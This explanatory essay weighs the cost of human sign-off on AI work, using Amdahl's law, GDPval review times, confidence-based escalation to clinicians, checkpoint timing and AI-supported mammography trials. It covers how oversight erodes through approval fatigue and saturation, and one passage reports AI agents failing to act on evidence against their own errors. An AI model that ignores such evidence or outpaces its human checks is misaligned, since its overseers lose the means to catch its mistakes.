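# How much of the gain from AI automation survives when people keep the key decisions

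## The question and the arithmetic of human sign-off

An organisation that automates work with artificial intelligence must also decide how much authority to give the AI. Under full delegation, AI does the work and makes the decisions, and no step requires a person. A restrained actor is a firm, laboratory or state that automates most of a process but keeps people at chosen points to check what the AI has produced or decide whether it may go ahead. Keeping people in these roles is usually called human oversight, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines as every mechanism by which people watch, validate, interrupt or overrule an automated system.

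One hopeful claim is that actors who keep only a few decisions for people would still get most of the gain from AI, so a rival that delegates everything would get little extra. The reasoning is that most of the gain comes from doing the work faster, and deciding takes little time compared with doing. Many writers on AI risk expect the opposite. For instance, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) write in *Gradual Disempowerment* that companies with strict human oversight would probably fall well behind those that give it up.

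The answer matters to any agreement that limits delegation to AI, because firms or states would keep such an agreement more easily if they had little to gain by breaking it. If they had a lot to gain, they would need inspections and penalties strong enough to deter them.

Everything then hangs on what "little extra" means, and two reasonable ways of measuring it give answers that lie very far apart.

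### Three ways to keep a person in the process

Under *sampled review*, people check a fraction of what the AI produces, before or after it takes effect, choosing cases at random or favoring the riskier ones. In supermarkets with self-scan tills, for example, shoppers scan their own goods and staff re-scan an occasional basket.

Under *exception-only escalation*, the AI handles ordinary cases and passes a case to a person only when a rule or its own uncertainty triggers it. For example, a card issuer's software might approve a customer's weekly groceries at once but hold an unusual purchase abroad until someone has called the customer.

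With *approval of irreversible actions*, the AI acts freely when it can undo the result and waits for a person's approval when it can't. An email assistant working this way would sort, label and draft messages on its own, but would ask before sending a message or emptying the bin.

Software designers already build for human sign-off. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) sets out a design for programs that AI agents run, with checkpoints at actions the designer lists in advance and further reviews when the coordinating software detects unusual behaviour or mounting cost. The paper warns that too many requests use up the efficiency expected from delegation, and that people review badly when requests are frequent or hurried.

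For the arithmetic, these arrangements differ mainly in what determines the share of cases that reach a person. With sampled review, the organisation chooses the share. With escalation, it depends on how often the AI meets unusual cases and how well it recognises them. With approval of irreversible actions, it depends on the kind of work, so a process made up of payments stops at nearly every step, while one made up of drafts hardly ever stops. A spot check can happen after the action, but an approval has to come before it, so the work has to wait.

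### Amdahl's law

The standard tool for this kind of question comes from computer design. The engineer Gene Amdahl (1967) wrote *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* against the idea that many processors working side by side would soon outperform single fast ones. By his count, about 40% of the instructions that computers executed in production runs were for managing data, which he called housekeeping. This work seemed to run only in sequence. He thought a dedicated machine might cut its share in half, but that cutting it to a third of its size was highly improbable. Housekeeping alone would then limit throughput to five to seven times the sequential rate, however many processors worked on the rest.

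His paper contains no equations. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, writes out the formula that now carries the name, and it takes three steps to derive. Take a job that lasts one unit of time on an ordinary machine. A fraction *s* of it has to run in sequence, and processors can share the remaining fraction, *p* = 1 − *s*. With *N* processors the shared part shrinks to *p*/*N* while the sequential part stays as it was, so the job now lasts *s* + *p*/*N*. The speedup is the old time divided by the new time:

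speedup = 1 / (*s* + *p*/*N*)

As *N* grows, *p*/*N* approaches zero and the speedup approaches 1/*s*. If a fifth of the job is sequential, adding processors can never make it more than five times as fast, the lower end of Amdahl's range.

The formula holds for any improvement that speeds up part of a job, not only for added processors. *N* is then the factor by which that part speeds up, and *s* is the share of the job the improvement leaves unchanged. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the formula to work with AI, replacing processors with agents and the sequential share with the share of decisions that need human judgement.

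### One task, two answers

Suppose a task takes a person 100 minutes. AI does it in 1 minute, and a person needs 5 minutes to sign off on the result. The task then takes 1 minute under full delegation and 6 minutes with human sign-off.

AI does not speed up sign-off. Sign-off takes five minutes, or 5% of the original 100, so *s* is 0.05, while the 100 minutes of doing the task shrink by a factor of 100. (The five minutes are new work rather than part of the original 100, so the two shares add up to 1.05 instead of 1, but the formula still works.) The restrained actor's speedup is 1 / (0.05 + 0.01), or about 16.7, compared with 1 / 0.01, or 100, without sign-off. However fast the AI becomes, the restrained actor's speedup can never exceed 1 / 0.05, or 20, while full delegation has no such ceiling.

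One measure of how much of the gain the restrained actor keeps is *retained savings*, the time saved under restraint divided by the time saved under full delegation. Restraint saves 94 minutes and full delegation saves 99, so retained savings are 94/99, about 95%. Another measure is *retained throughput*, which compares output per unit of time in the same way. The restrained actor finishes a task every six minutes and the fully delegating actor finishes one every minute, so retained throughput is 1/6, about 17%. This is also the ratio of their speedups, 16.7 to 100.

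Both figures are correct, and which one applies depends on how much work an organisation has. Retained savings describe a small office with four such tasks a day. The tasks take 400 minutes by hand, 24 minutes using AI with sign-off, and 4 minutes using AI alone. Giving up sign-off would save the office 20 minutes a day, which it might not notice. Retained throughput describes an organisation with a backlog it will never clear. In a 480-minute day, one person working by hand finishes almost five tasks, AI with sign-off finishes 80, and AI alone finishes 480. The changeover comes at 80 tasks a day, the most that one person can complete using AI with sign-off.

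Few real tasks stand alone, however. Suppose that each one also involves 30 minutes of work that neither actor can speed up, such as a meeting with the client. Full delegation now takes 31 minutes per task and restraint takes 36, so retained throughput rises to 31/36, or about 86%, although sign-off and the AI's work take as long as before. Retained savings do not change, because restraint still saves 94 minutes per task and full delegation still saves 99.

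If people skip the meeting and review only one task in ten, sign-off takes an average of half a minute per task. Each task then averages 1.5 minutes including sign-off, so retained throughput is 1/1.5, or about 67%.

| Arrangement | Minutes per task, full delegation | Minutes per task, restraint | Retained savings | Retained throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off on every task | 1 | 6 | 95% | 17% |
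| Sign-off on every task, plus 30 minutes of other work | 31 | 36 | 95% | 86% |
| Sign-off on one task in ten | 1 | 1.5 | 99.5% | 67% |

In the last row, cutting review by nine-tenths still leaves a third of the output missing, because review adds an average of half a minute to each one-minute task. To keep 90% of the throughput in this simplified version of the example, the restrained actor could review only about one task in 45.

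Two short formulas show why the columns part company. Let *H* be the time a person used to take, *a* the AI's time, *r* the time for one sign-off, *q* the share of tasks that get one, and *w* the other work that nobody can speed up. Then:

retained savings = 1 − *qr* / (*H* − *a*)

retained throughput = (*w* + *a*) / (*w* + *a* + *qr*)

Retained savings compare the time sign-off takes with the time people used to take (*H*), while retained throughput compares it with the time the rest of the process takes now (*w*). How long the job used to take doesn't matter against a rival that has already automated, which is the main reason to distrust the 95% as a guide to competition.

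The table leaves out the time needed to fix mistakes that a reviewer finds. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses how much to delegate and how carefully to check, and who redoes the task by hand after catching an error. In the 100-minute example, suppose that the AI gets one task in twenty wrong and that sign-off catches every error. Repairs then take five minutes per task on average, as long as sign-off itself. The restrained actor's average rises from 6 minutes to 11, retained savings fall to 90% and retained throughput falls to 9%. It is odd to count this extra time against oversight, since the fully delegating rival avoids it by letting one task in twenty go out wrong. Whether the rival comes out ahead depends on how much harm a wrong result does, which neither column counts.

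### Labour and delay

The 17% figure also depends on the AI standing idle while the person reads, which few organisations would accept for long.

Sign-off takes five minutes of a person's paid attention, and it may also delay the task and whatever depends on it. The six-minute total combines this labour and delay, but they can be separated if the AI starts the next task while the person is still reading the last one. The process then runs at the pace of its slower stage. With one reviewer, it completes a task every five minutes, or 20% of the rival's output, which is hardly better than before. Adding reviewers raises the pace proportionally, until five reviewers sign off one task every minute, the same rate as under full delegation. Retained throughput is then 100%, although each result still takes five minutes of labour and arrives five minutes later than the rival's. If the check can follow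 the release of the result, as a spot check can, the delay disappears and only the wage bill remains.

Whether that wage bill is small or large depends on the comparison. To complete one task a minute by hand, an organisation needs a hundred people working at any moment. With AI and human sign-off it needs five, and with full delegation it needs none. AI with sign-off therefore removes 95% of the labour, which supports the hopeful claim. But in a trade where labour was the main cost, a rival that delegates fully now pays only for computing, so the wages of five people can make a large difference to the price of each unit.

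Parallel sign-off works only when the next piece of work does not depend on the decision. An AI processing separate insurance claims can start the next claim while a person reviews the last one. An AI designing a machine whose parts must fit together has to wait for approval of each part or risk having to discard later work. An irreversible action that needs approval must always wait for it, though the AI can often do other work in the meantime.

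Liang finds the same split in a deliberately simplified model of teams. Dividing a large task among several people, each with AI agents, shortens the elapsed time, which in the best case grows only with the square root of the task's size. Total human effort still grows in direct proportion to the task's size.

*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) treats the number of people able to check AI output as fixed in the short run, and separates out the portion of checking that machines can do, which is a fifth in its worked example. When the AI's output doubles, the share of the remaining checks that people can cover falls from half to a quarter, and the checked share of all output falls from 60% to 40%. In the 100-minute example, one reviewer can sign off 96 tasks in a working day while one AI produces 480, so a fifth of the output gets checked. With a second AI, that share falls to a tenth. Checking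 one task in ten may therefore be a deliberate policy, or there may be too few reviewers to check more. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical study of how AI finds new knowledge, derives a general limit: where checking a candidate result takes far more resources than generating it, the rate of discovery depends mainly on the speed of checking.

### Whether the checking grows with the work

An old objection to Amdahl's law would help the restrained actor if it carried over. Gustafson, whose group ran a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories, pointed out that the law assumes a fixed amount of work. In the group's three physical simulations, the sequential share was between 0.4% and 0.8%. The formula allows speedups of roughly 110 to 200 for shares of that size, but the group reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021. It had given the bigger machine bigger problems. The parallel part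 of each problem grew with the machine, while the sequential part, such as loading the program, stayed about the same size.

A sign-off that took five minutes however much work it covered would behave like loading the program. If an AI works for an hour on sixty tasks and a manager then approves the batch in five minutes, the process takes 65 minutes where full delegation takes 60, so retained throughput is 92%. Liang's model assumes that such a sign-off is not a meaningful check, because meaningful verification has to inspect at least some fixed fraction of the output, and the effort therefore grows in step with the volume. *NOVA* allows for the worse possibility that the effort of checking grows faster than the length of the output. Liang makes an exception for work that a machine can verify, such as code with good tests or mathematics with formal proofs, where the human part could shrink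 to something close to a constant. Retained throughput therefore depends mainly on how much of the checking needs human judgement.

More reliable AI also needs less frequent checks, which makes human sign-off somewhat easier to keep. Liang notes that an agent which gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step job without error only about 37% of the time. By Liang's formula, keeping each stretch between checkpoints at least 80% reliable requires a checkpoint every 22 steps. At 99.9% reliability per step, it requires one every 223 steps, or about a tenth as many checks. In the formula for retained throughput, if the process contains no other work, a tenfold increase in the AI's speed is canceled out when the share of tasks that need a check falls to a tenth. If the AI gains speed without gaining reliability, retained throughput falls. Forecasts of how much throughput will be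 lost to oversight therefore depend partly on whether speed or reliability improves faster.

### Five minutes that turn into thirty seconds

All of these calculations assume that a five-minute sign-off stays five minutes long. If reviewers who are bored or behind schedule come to spend half a minute on each task, the average time per task drops from 6 minutes to 1.5 and retained throughput rises from 17% to 67%. Careful review of one task in ten gives the same 67%, so this measure can't distinguish it from hurried review of every task, in which people may examine none of the work properly.

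This is a common way for oversight to fail. Mitchell and colleagues collect evidence of approval fatigue, in which users of AI agents face so many requests for permission that they stop attending to what they approve, and of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. They also argue that reviewing only the finished output misses many of an agent's errors, so people need to follow the work while it is under way. If they are right, the estimate of five minutes at the end was too low. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term oversight saturation for when agents produce more than people can review, and notes that it can begin unnoticed, long before any particular failure gets through. High retained throughput therefore supports restraint only where someone has confirmed that the checks still catch errors.

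### Cheap while something else is slow

Amdahl's law can thus be read in two opposite ways. One is that human sign-off reduces output only slightly while another step is slow. In the version of the example with a 30-minute meeting, the actor who keeps sign-off produces only 14% less than the rival, and a rival trying to pull ahead would gain more by shortening the meeting than by removing the reviewer.

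But organisations do cut other work, such as meetings. If the other work falls from 30 minutes to 3, retained throughput drops from 86% to 44%, even though the reviewer works exactly as before. If the other work disappears and the AI becomes ten times as fast, retained throughput is 2%. Retained savings are 95% in every one of these cases. Amdahl made the same point about computers in 1967, arguing that effort spent on high parallel processing rates is wasted unless sequential rates improve by nearly as much. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts a widening gap between the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying it, because computing power and accumulated knowledge lower the first while slow feedback and scarce expertise raise the second. It predicts that firms will therefore deploy unverified work rather than wait for the people who could verify it.

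Each step towards full automation also gives a larger speedup than the last, as Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) observe of AI research in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. If the 100-minute task is split into ten stages of ten minutes each, and AI can do any stage in a tenth of a minute, every stage handed from a person to AI saves 9.9 minutes. The first handover cuts the total from 100 minutes to 90.1, making the process 1.1 times as fast. The first nine together cut it to 10.9 minutes, making the process about nine times as fast. The tenth cuts it to 1 minute, making the process almost eleven times as fast again.

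## Professional documents reviewed by experts

The hundred-minute task was hypothetical, and its five-minute sign-off may have made the restrained actor look better than it should. A test on real office work needs three numbers: how long an expert takes to produce a document, how long an expert takes to review one, and how often the AI's version is good enough to use. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study done for OpenAI, gives all three.

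### How GDPval grades AI against experts

GDPval is a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. OpenAI drew the occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and kept those done mostly on computers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and what the professional produced in response, such as a slide deck, a spreadsheet or a design drawing.

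For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled products. Each AI model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. The blinding was imperfect, because some models have a recognisable style and the products from xAI's Grok occasionally included its name. Two experts reached the same verdict in 71% of comparisons.

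In the study's time calculations, an AI's success rate is the share of comparisons in which the expert preferred the AI's work to the human's. GPT-5, OpenAI's strongest model in the study, had a rate of 39%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall, with 47.6% when ties count as successes.

### Review, then redo the failures

An average task took an expert 404 minutes, by the professionals' own estimates, which other experts checked. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast, which works out at about four and a half minutes. But this comparison treats the AI's product as finished the moment it appears. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore also calculate the time for a workflow in which an expert reads the AI's product, accepts it if it is good enough, and otherwise does the whole task by hand:

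expected time = model time + review time + (1 − success rate) × human time

Review took 109 minutes on average. The total time per task includes the model's time and the review in every case, plus a full 404-minute manual job in the cases where the AI failed, which was 61% for GPT-5. GPT-5's average is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which reduces the speed-up from 90-fold to 1.12-fold.

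Reviewing a model's work takes time even when the expert ends up rejecting it, so a weak model slows the expert down. Based on the paper's averages, the workflow saves time only if the model's success rate is above about 28%. GPT-4o, an older model, was 327 times as fast as an expert but succeeded in only 12.5% of comparisons, so an expert who reviewed its work would have taken longer than one who worked without it.

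Success rates have since risen a lot. Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro* gives April 2026 GDPval scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table below applies the formula to these rates, using the 2025 human, review and model times.

| Success rate | Minutes per document | Speed-up over unaided work | Retained savings | Retained throughput |
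|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39% (GPT-5) | 360 | 1.1 | 11% | 1.2% |
| 67.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 246 | 1.6 | 40% | 1.8% |
| 80% (about Claude Opus 4.7) | 194 | 2.1 | 52% | 2.3% |
| 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 174 | 2.3 | 57% | 2.6% |
| 100% | 113 | 3.6 | 73% | 4.0% |

Companies have released stronger models since April, but there is a limit to how much they can add, as the last row shows. A model that never failed would still leave 109 minutes of reading, so the speed-up would be 3.6, or 3.7 if the model took no time. An expert can also ask the AI to try again instead of taking over. If every new attempt had the same chance of success, GPT-5.5's success rate would give a speed-up of 3.0, which is closer to that limit but still below it.

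Review here takes 27% as long as the work, against 5% in the invented example, so much of the hopeful claim does not hold here. The restrained actor keeps a little over half of the savings with GPT-5.5 and could never keep more than about three-quarters. The throughput column assumes one expert and an AI that waits for them. If experts work in parallel, it takes about 38 of them to keep up with an AI that produces a document every four and a half minutes. Writing every document by hand at that rate would take 90 experts, and full delegation would take none.

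The cost gap is just as wide. At the paper's wage rates, an average document cost $361 to produce by hand and $86 to review, while running GPT-5 cost about 76 cents. Even if the model made no mistakes, a firm that reviewed every document would pay about $87 for each, while a firm that skipped review would pay less than a dollar.

Several of these inputs are rough. The 109 minutes comes from graders who were new to each task and had more than one product to compare, so a manager who had set the task might be quicker. If review took half as long, the ceiling would rise to about 6.8. The paper also leaves out the review that a human author's work would normally get, and counting it would lift the ceiling to about 4.5. A separate table in the paper gives the mean time for the same 220 tasks as 9.5 hours, not 404 minutes, which would put the ceiling near 5. Each of these changes makes reviewed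 AI look better against unaided work, but none brings it near a rival who uses AI output without reading it.

The success rates, by contrast, may be too high. GDPval's requests come with their full context, and GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length. Success rates can be much lower on harder work. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, tested models on tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, and the best model scored 12% at the beginning of November 2026. That figure is out of date, since Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that a newer model had taken the lead by the end of the month. But if an AI succeeded only 12% of the time on documents with GDPval's timings, an expert would do better to work alone.

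### Reviewing one document in ten

Reviewing only a sample of documents avoids the ceiling because most documents never reach an expert. If the AI succeeds 80% of the time, and an expert reviews a random tenth of the documents and redoes any that fail, each reviewed document takes an average of about 190 minutes of the expert's time (109 minutes to review, plus 20% of the 404 minutes needed to redo it). That averages 19 minutes across all documents. Adding the model's four and a half minutes gives about 23 minutes per document, 17 times as fast as working by hand. Counting only the expert's time, the process is 21 times as fast.

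However, one document in five is defective, and the firm sends out nine-tenths of those unread, so 18% of its documents ship with a defect. The 17-fold or 21-fold figure leaves out the cost of these defects.

At an 80% success rate, an expert has to read five documents on average to find one bad one, which takes 545 minutes, and then spends 404 minutes redoing it. Removing each defect therefore takes 949 minutes, nearly 16 hours, or about $790 at the paper's wage rates. Full review pays for itself only if a defect would cost more than that. A firm that looks only at its own costs will send documents out unread if a bad one costs it less, even when clients or the public suffer more. Better models raise the cost of removing each defect, because the expert has to read more good documents to find a bad one. At GPT-5.5's success rate it is about $930.

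Whether $790 is a lot depends on how serious the failures are. A failure in GDPval means only that a grader preferred the expert's product to the AI's. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to grade the severity of GPT-5's failures, about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". About 3% were "catastrophic", a category that covers wrong diagnoses, advice to commit fraud and insults to a customer. In another 23%, the new grader preferred the AI's product. The remaining ratings, nearly half, were for products that were usable but weaker than the expert's.

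If a later model's failures divided in the same way, which is a guess, the 18% would include about 5 percentage points of documents unfit for use, and about one document in 185 would be catastrophic. A firm that cared only about the catastrophes would have to read 167 documents to find each one, at a cost of about $14,700 including the redo. Insulting a customer will often do less than $14,700 of harm, but a wrong diagnosis can do far more. The paper acknowledges that its time and cost figures leave out catastrophic mistakes, so they are a poor guide in medicine or law.

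The severity grades also suggest that the review-and-redo formula is too strict for everyday work. An expert who redid only the products unfit for use, and accepted the weaker but usable ones, would work 2.2 times as fast with GPT-5 instead of 1.1 times. So the restrained actor's speed depends on its quality standard as well as its model.

### Letting the AI's confidence choose the cases

When reviewers check a random sample, most of the documents they read are good. Exception-only escalation does better if the AI is least confident about the cases it gets wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this for Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Sixteen AI systems each answered 750 audit questions about patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The systems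 could answer yes, no, or that the record lacked the data or was medically ambiguous, and they stated their confidence as a percentage.

An answer went through if its confidence reached a set threshold, and otherwise went to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then:

reliability = share accepted × success rate of accepted answers + share reviewed × success rate of review

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians would get 90% of the cases they reviewed right, but no clinician reviewed these cases. For each system, they used half of the cases to find the threshold that required the least review while reaching 81% reliability, five points above the 76% target. They then tested that threshold on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower end of the margin of error for its reliability stayed above 76%.

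Without oversight, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were about equally accurate, with 72.8% and 72.5% of answers right. To qualify, however, GPT-5.4 had to pass 39.2% of its cases to a clinician, and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. The difference arose because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer from the same model were picked at random, Sonnet 5 had stated higher confidence in the right one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%, where chance would give 50%.

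If the same share of Sonnet 5's cases had gone to clinicians at random, about 78% of all cases would have been correct. Choosing them by the model's confidence raised the estimate to 85.6%. For GPT-5.4, random choice would have given about 80% and choosing by confidence gave 82.8%, so its confidence added little. The random figures assume that each system's accuracy was the same in both halves of the cases. Across the sixteen systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to the quality of the confidence signal, so a more accurate model is not necessarily easier to supervise.

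The 76% target is low for clinical work, and the share of cases needing review rises steeply above it. At a target of 85%, every system sent more than 90% of its cases to review. Much of this increase comes from the study's design, because the five-point margin raises an 85% target to 90%, the accuracy the study assumes for the clinicians.

Results at a single target can also mislead. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide, yet Qwen needed 61.9% review and MiniMax 33.9%. Qwen's nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points, so some of its review went toward reliability beyond what was required. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence took only five different values, and no threshold short of reviewing everything met the target. Sonnet 5 needed less review than GPT-5.4 despite overshooting the target by more, so overshooting doesn't explain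 the difference between them.

### Whether review grows with the document

The average GDPval task takes a person most of a working day. AI can take on much longer tasks, and if review grows as fast as the work, a ceiling like 3.6 applies to them too. Liang's "novelty bottleneck" model is the fullest argument that human effort does grow that fast.

The model treats a task as a series of *E* decisions. An AI can guess many of them from similar work, but some are novel, meaning that it can't predict what the person wants. The person's effort has four parts: specifying the novel decisions, verifying the output, correcting errors, and dividing the task into pieces that the AI can handle. Each part costs a fixed average amount per decision, so the total is:

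human effort = (*ν* + *c*<sub>v</sub> + *c*<sub>c</sub> + *c*<sub>d</sub>) × *E*

Here *ν* is the share of decisions that are novel, and the other three terms are the effort per decision spent on verifying, correcting and dividing. A better AI shrinks the terms in the brackets, but effort still grows in proportion to the size of the task unless all four terms fall to zero.

The result depends on the assumptions that the decisions are roughly independent, so that each needs its own bit of instruction, and that a constant share of them is novel. Liang calls the derivation "essentially bookkeeping". The paper's simulations follow the same rules, so their agreement with the formula isn't evidence for it.

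Both assumptions are open to doubt. A single instruction can settle many later choices, as a house style does for the wording of a long report, so the effort of specifying may grow more slowly than the task. If an AI learned a person's preferences as it worked, it would meet fewer novel decisions over time, and the effort might grow only with the logarithm of the task's size. Liang thinks this is the most likely way for the model to fail, but argues that current systems don't learn in this sense, because they take in new context during a task without changing their weights. The model's sharpest prediction is that effort either grows in proportion to the task or stays constant, with nothing in between, and Liang considers this the prediction most likely to be wrong.

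Both doubts concern instructions rather than reading, which would still grow in step with the document.

The model also separates the effort of oversight from the effort of explaining what one wants. In the simulation of a highly capable AI, 30% of decisions are novel and the person spends 36% of the effort that unaided work would take. Explaining accounts for 30 of those 36 percentage points, and checking and correcting for only about six. Liang chose these values rather than measuring them. But if they were right, a rival who gave up checking and still had to explain what it wanted would save only about a sixth of the effort that the person spends with the AI.

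GDPval's formula leaves out the time spent writing the request, so it exaggerates the gap between the two actors. If both spent 30 minutes briefing the AI for each document, retained throughput at GPT-5.5's success rate would rise from 2.6% to 17%. A rival could also skip the briefing and let the AI decide what to aim for, but it might get a document nobody wanted.

### Where to place a fixed number of checks

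In a long piece of work, an expert may have time to look at the draft only a few times. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, ask when those looks should come. In their model, an AI builds a document in *T* stages, such as sections, with only a partial idea of what the person wants. The person checks the draft after *K* of those stages, and each time the AI revises everything so far and carries on. The best schedule *S*, with checks after stages *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>K</sub>, is the one that makes this total smallest:

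*J*(*S*) = E[ Σ<sub>t</sub> ‖*w*<sub>t</sub> − *z*<sub>t</sub>‖² ] + Σ<sub>k</sub> *c*(*s*<sub>k</sub>)

In the first part, *w*<sub>t</sub> is what the finished document contains at stage *t* and *z*<sub>t</sub> is what the person wanted there. This part is the expected value (E) of the squared distance between them, summed over all stages. The second part is the total cost of the checks. The number of checks is fixed in advance, so the formula determines only their timing.

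The result depends mostly on three assumptions. The AI's error grows with each stage since the last check. A check reduces the error in the parts it covers to a fixed fraction of what it was. A late check takes longer than an early one because the person has to read a longer draft.

If checks cost nothing, the best gaps between them differ by at most one stage. If later checks cost more, the best gaps stay the same or grow as the work goes on, so the checks tend to gather near the start, a result called the nonuniformity principle. If the cost rises steeply enough, the person should make all the checks one after another at the start and then leave the AI to work alone.

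In an example with ten stages and three checks, each check halves the squared error and the AI's error grows in equal steps on average. The placement of the checks then depends on the effort of reading one more stage, divided by the error that one unsupervised stage adds. Luo and Ding's procedure puts them after stages 2, 5 and 8 when this ratio is 0.2, after stages 1, 4 and 8 when it is 0.6, and after stages 1, 2 and 3 when it is above 6. The checks move earlier because the person rereads the whole draft each time. Someone who read only the new material would do best with nearly even gaps.

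Luo and Ding ran two experiments, but language models played the human reviewer and the judge in both. In one, an AI wrote the related-work sections of 40 research papers in ten steps. Without checks, the sections scored 3.9 out of 10. With three checks, they scored between 4.9 and 5.1, and the differences between timings were mostly within the margin of error. The reviewer had to read 1,122 tokens (words or parts of words) when the checks came after steps 1, 4 and 9, and 1,797 when they came after steps 7, 8 and 9.

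In the other experiment, which covered ten web pages, timing mattered more. Checking after steps 1, 3 and 6 gave a score of 7.7, compared with 6.6 for three late checks, 6.2 for three at the very start and 4.4 for none. But evenly spaced checks after steps 2, 5 and 8 scored 7.6, compared with 7.0 for checks at widening gaps, after steps 1, 4 and 9. The experiments therefore give clearer support for avoiding late bunching than for widening the gaps.

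Evidence from failed AI work also supports checking early. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, most of which were answering research questions. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before an error showed in the result was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record held evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of these no agent acted on it. They relied on an AI to do the tracing. The sample also contains no successful runs, so it can't show how often an early check would have raised a false alarm.

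Early checks reduce the time an expert spends redoing work, which is about 61 of the 174 minutes per document at GPT-5.5's success rate. If they eliminated all of that time without adding any reading, the speed-up would rise from 2.3 to 3.6. In practice, early checks do add reading. To get past 3.6, the expert has to read less of what the AI writes or read it faster.

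## Breast cancer screening read partly by software

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer have already begun to read less. A screening programme invites healthy women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every two or three years, and nearly every image is normal. Each reading takes about a minute, but even a small country like Norway needs about half a million a year.

### Two readers for every mammogram

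In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) describes how this works in Norway. Each radiologist scores each breast from 1 (no sign of cancer) to 5 (high suspicion). If either gives a score of 2 or more, two or three radiologists discuss the case in a consensus meeting and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. In 2024, 7.2% of examinations went to a meeting, 3.2% led to a recall, and 0.63% led to a cancer diagnosis.

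Unlike the office work in GDPval, where one expert reviewed one product, breast screening already has one person check another. A programme can therefore remove one reader and still have someone look at every image.

Screening can go wrong by missing a cancer or by recalling a healthy woman. *Sensitivity* is the share of cancers that screening catches, and *specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom it clears. To measure sensitivity, researchers have to wait for the *interval cancers*, which are found after a normal result but before the next screening round.

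### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on giving up the second reader comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading supported by AI. The software gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas on the images. Examinations with scores from 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those with a score of 10 went to two, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. This is an unusual form of exception-only escalation, because a person still reads every ordinary case and the exceptions go to a second person as well.

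Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the standard group, 61,248 against 109,692, according to ScienceBlog. They also found more cancers in the AI group, 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0, as an expert panel reports in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. *Augmentation or erosion* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups and the recall rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without.

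The interval cancers took longer to count. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a ratio of 0.88 with a margin of error from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI arrangement if the trial could show that it produced at most 20% more interval cancers, and the upper end of the margin, 18% more, is just inside that limit. The trial therefore makes a serious loss of safety unlikely, but it doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a difference that chance would seldom produce, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

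AI support led radiologists to find about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared afterwards as interval cancers. Without AI, the remaining cancers, roughly 1.2 per 1,000, would have been found at a later screening round or never caused harm. The panel still thinks the benefit is real, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

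When MASAI used a single reader, it also gave that reader the software's marks, which neither reader in the standard group had. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of removing a reader from the effect of adding the marks.

Programmes that introduced AI without randomising women report gains of a similar size. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that Danish screening found 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 7.0 without it, with a third less reading. The German figures were 6.7 and 5.7. The women and clinics compared could have differed in other ways, so these results are weaker evidence than MASAI.

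### Examinations that nobody reads

A trial in Córdoba, Spain, came closer to full delegation. In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), the software, the same version that MASAI used, cleared the examinations it scored as low risk with no human reader. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that radiologists had to read only about a third of the examinations.

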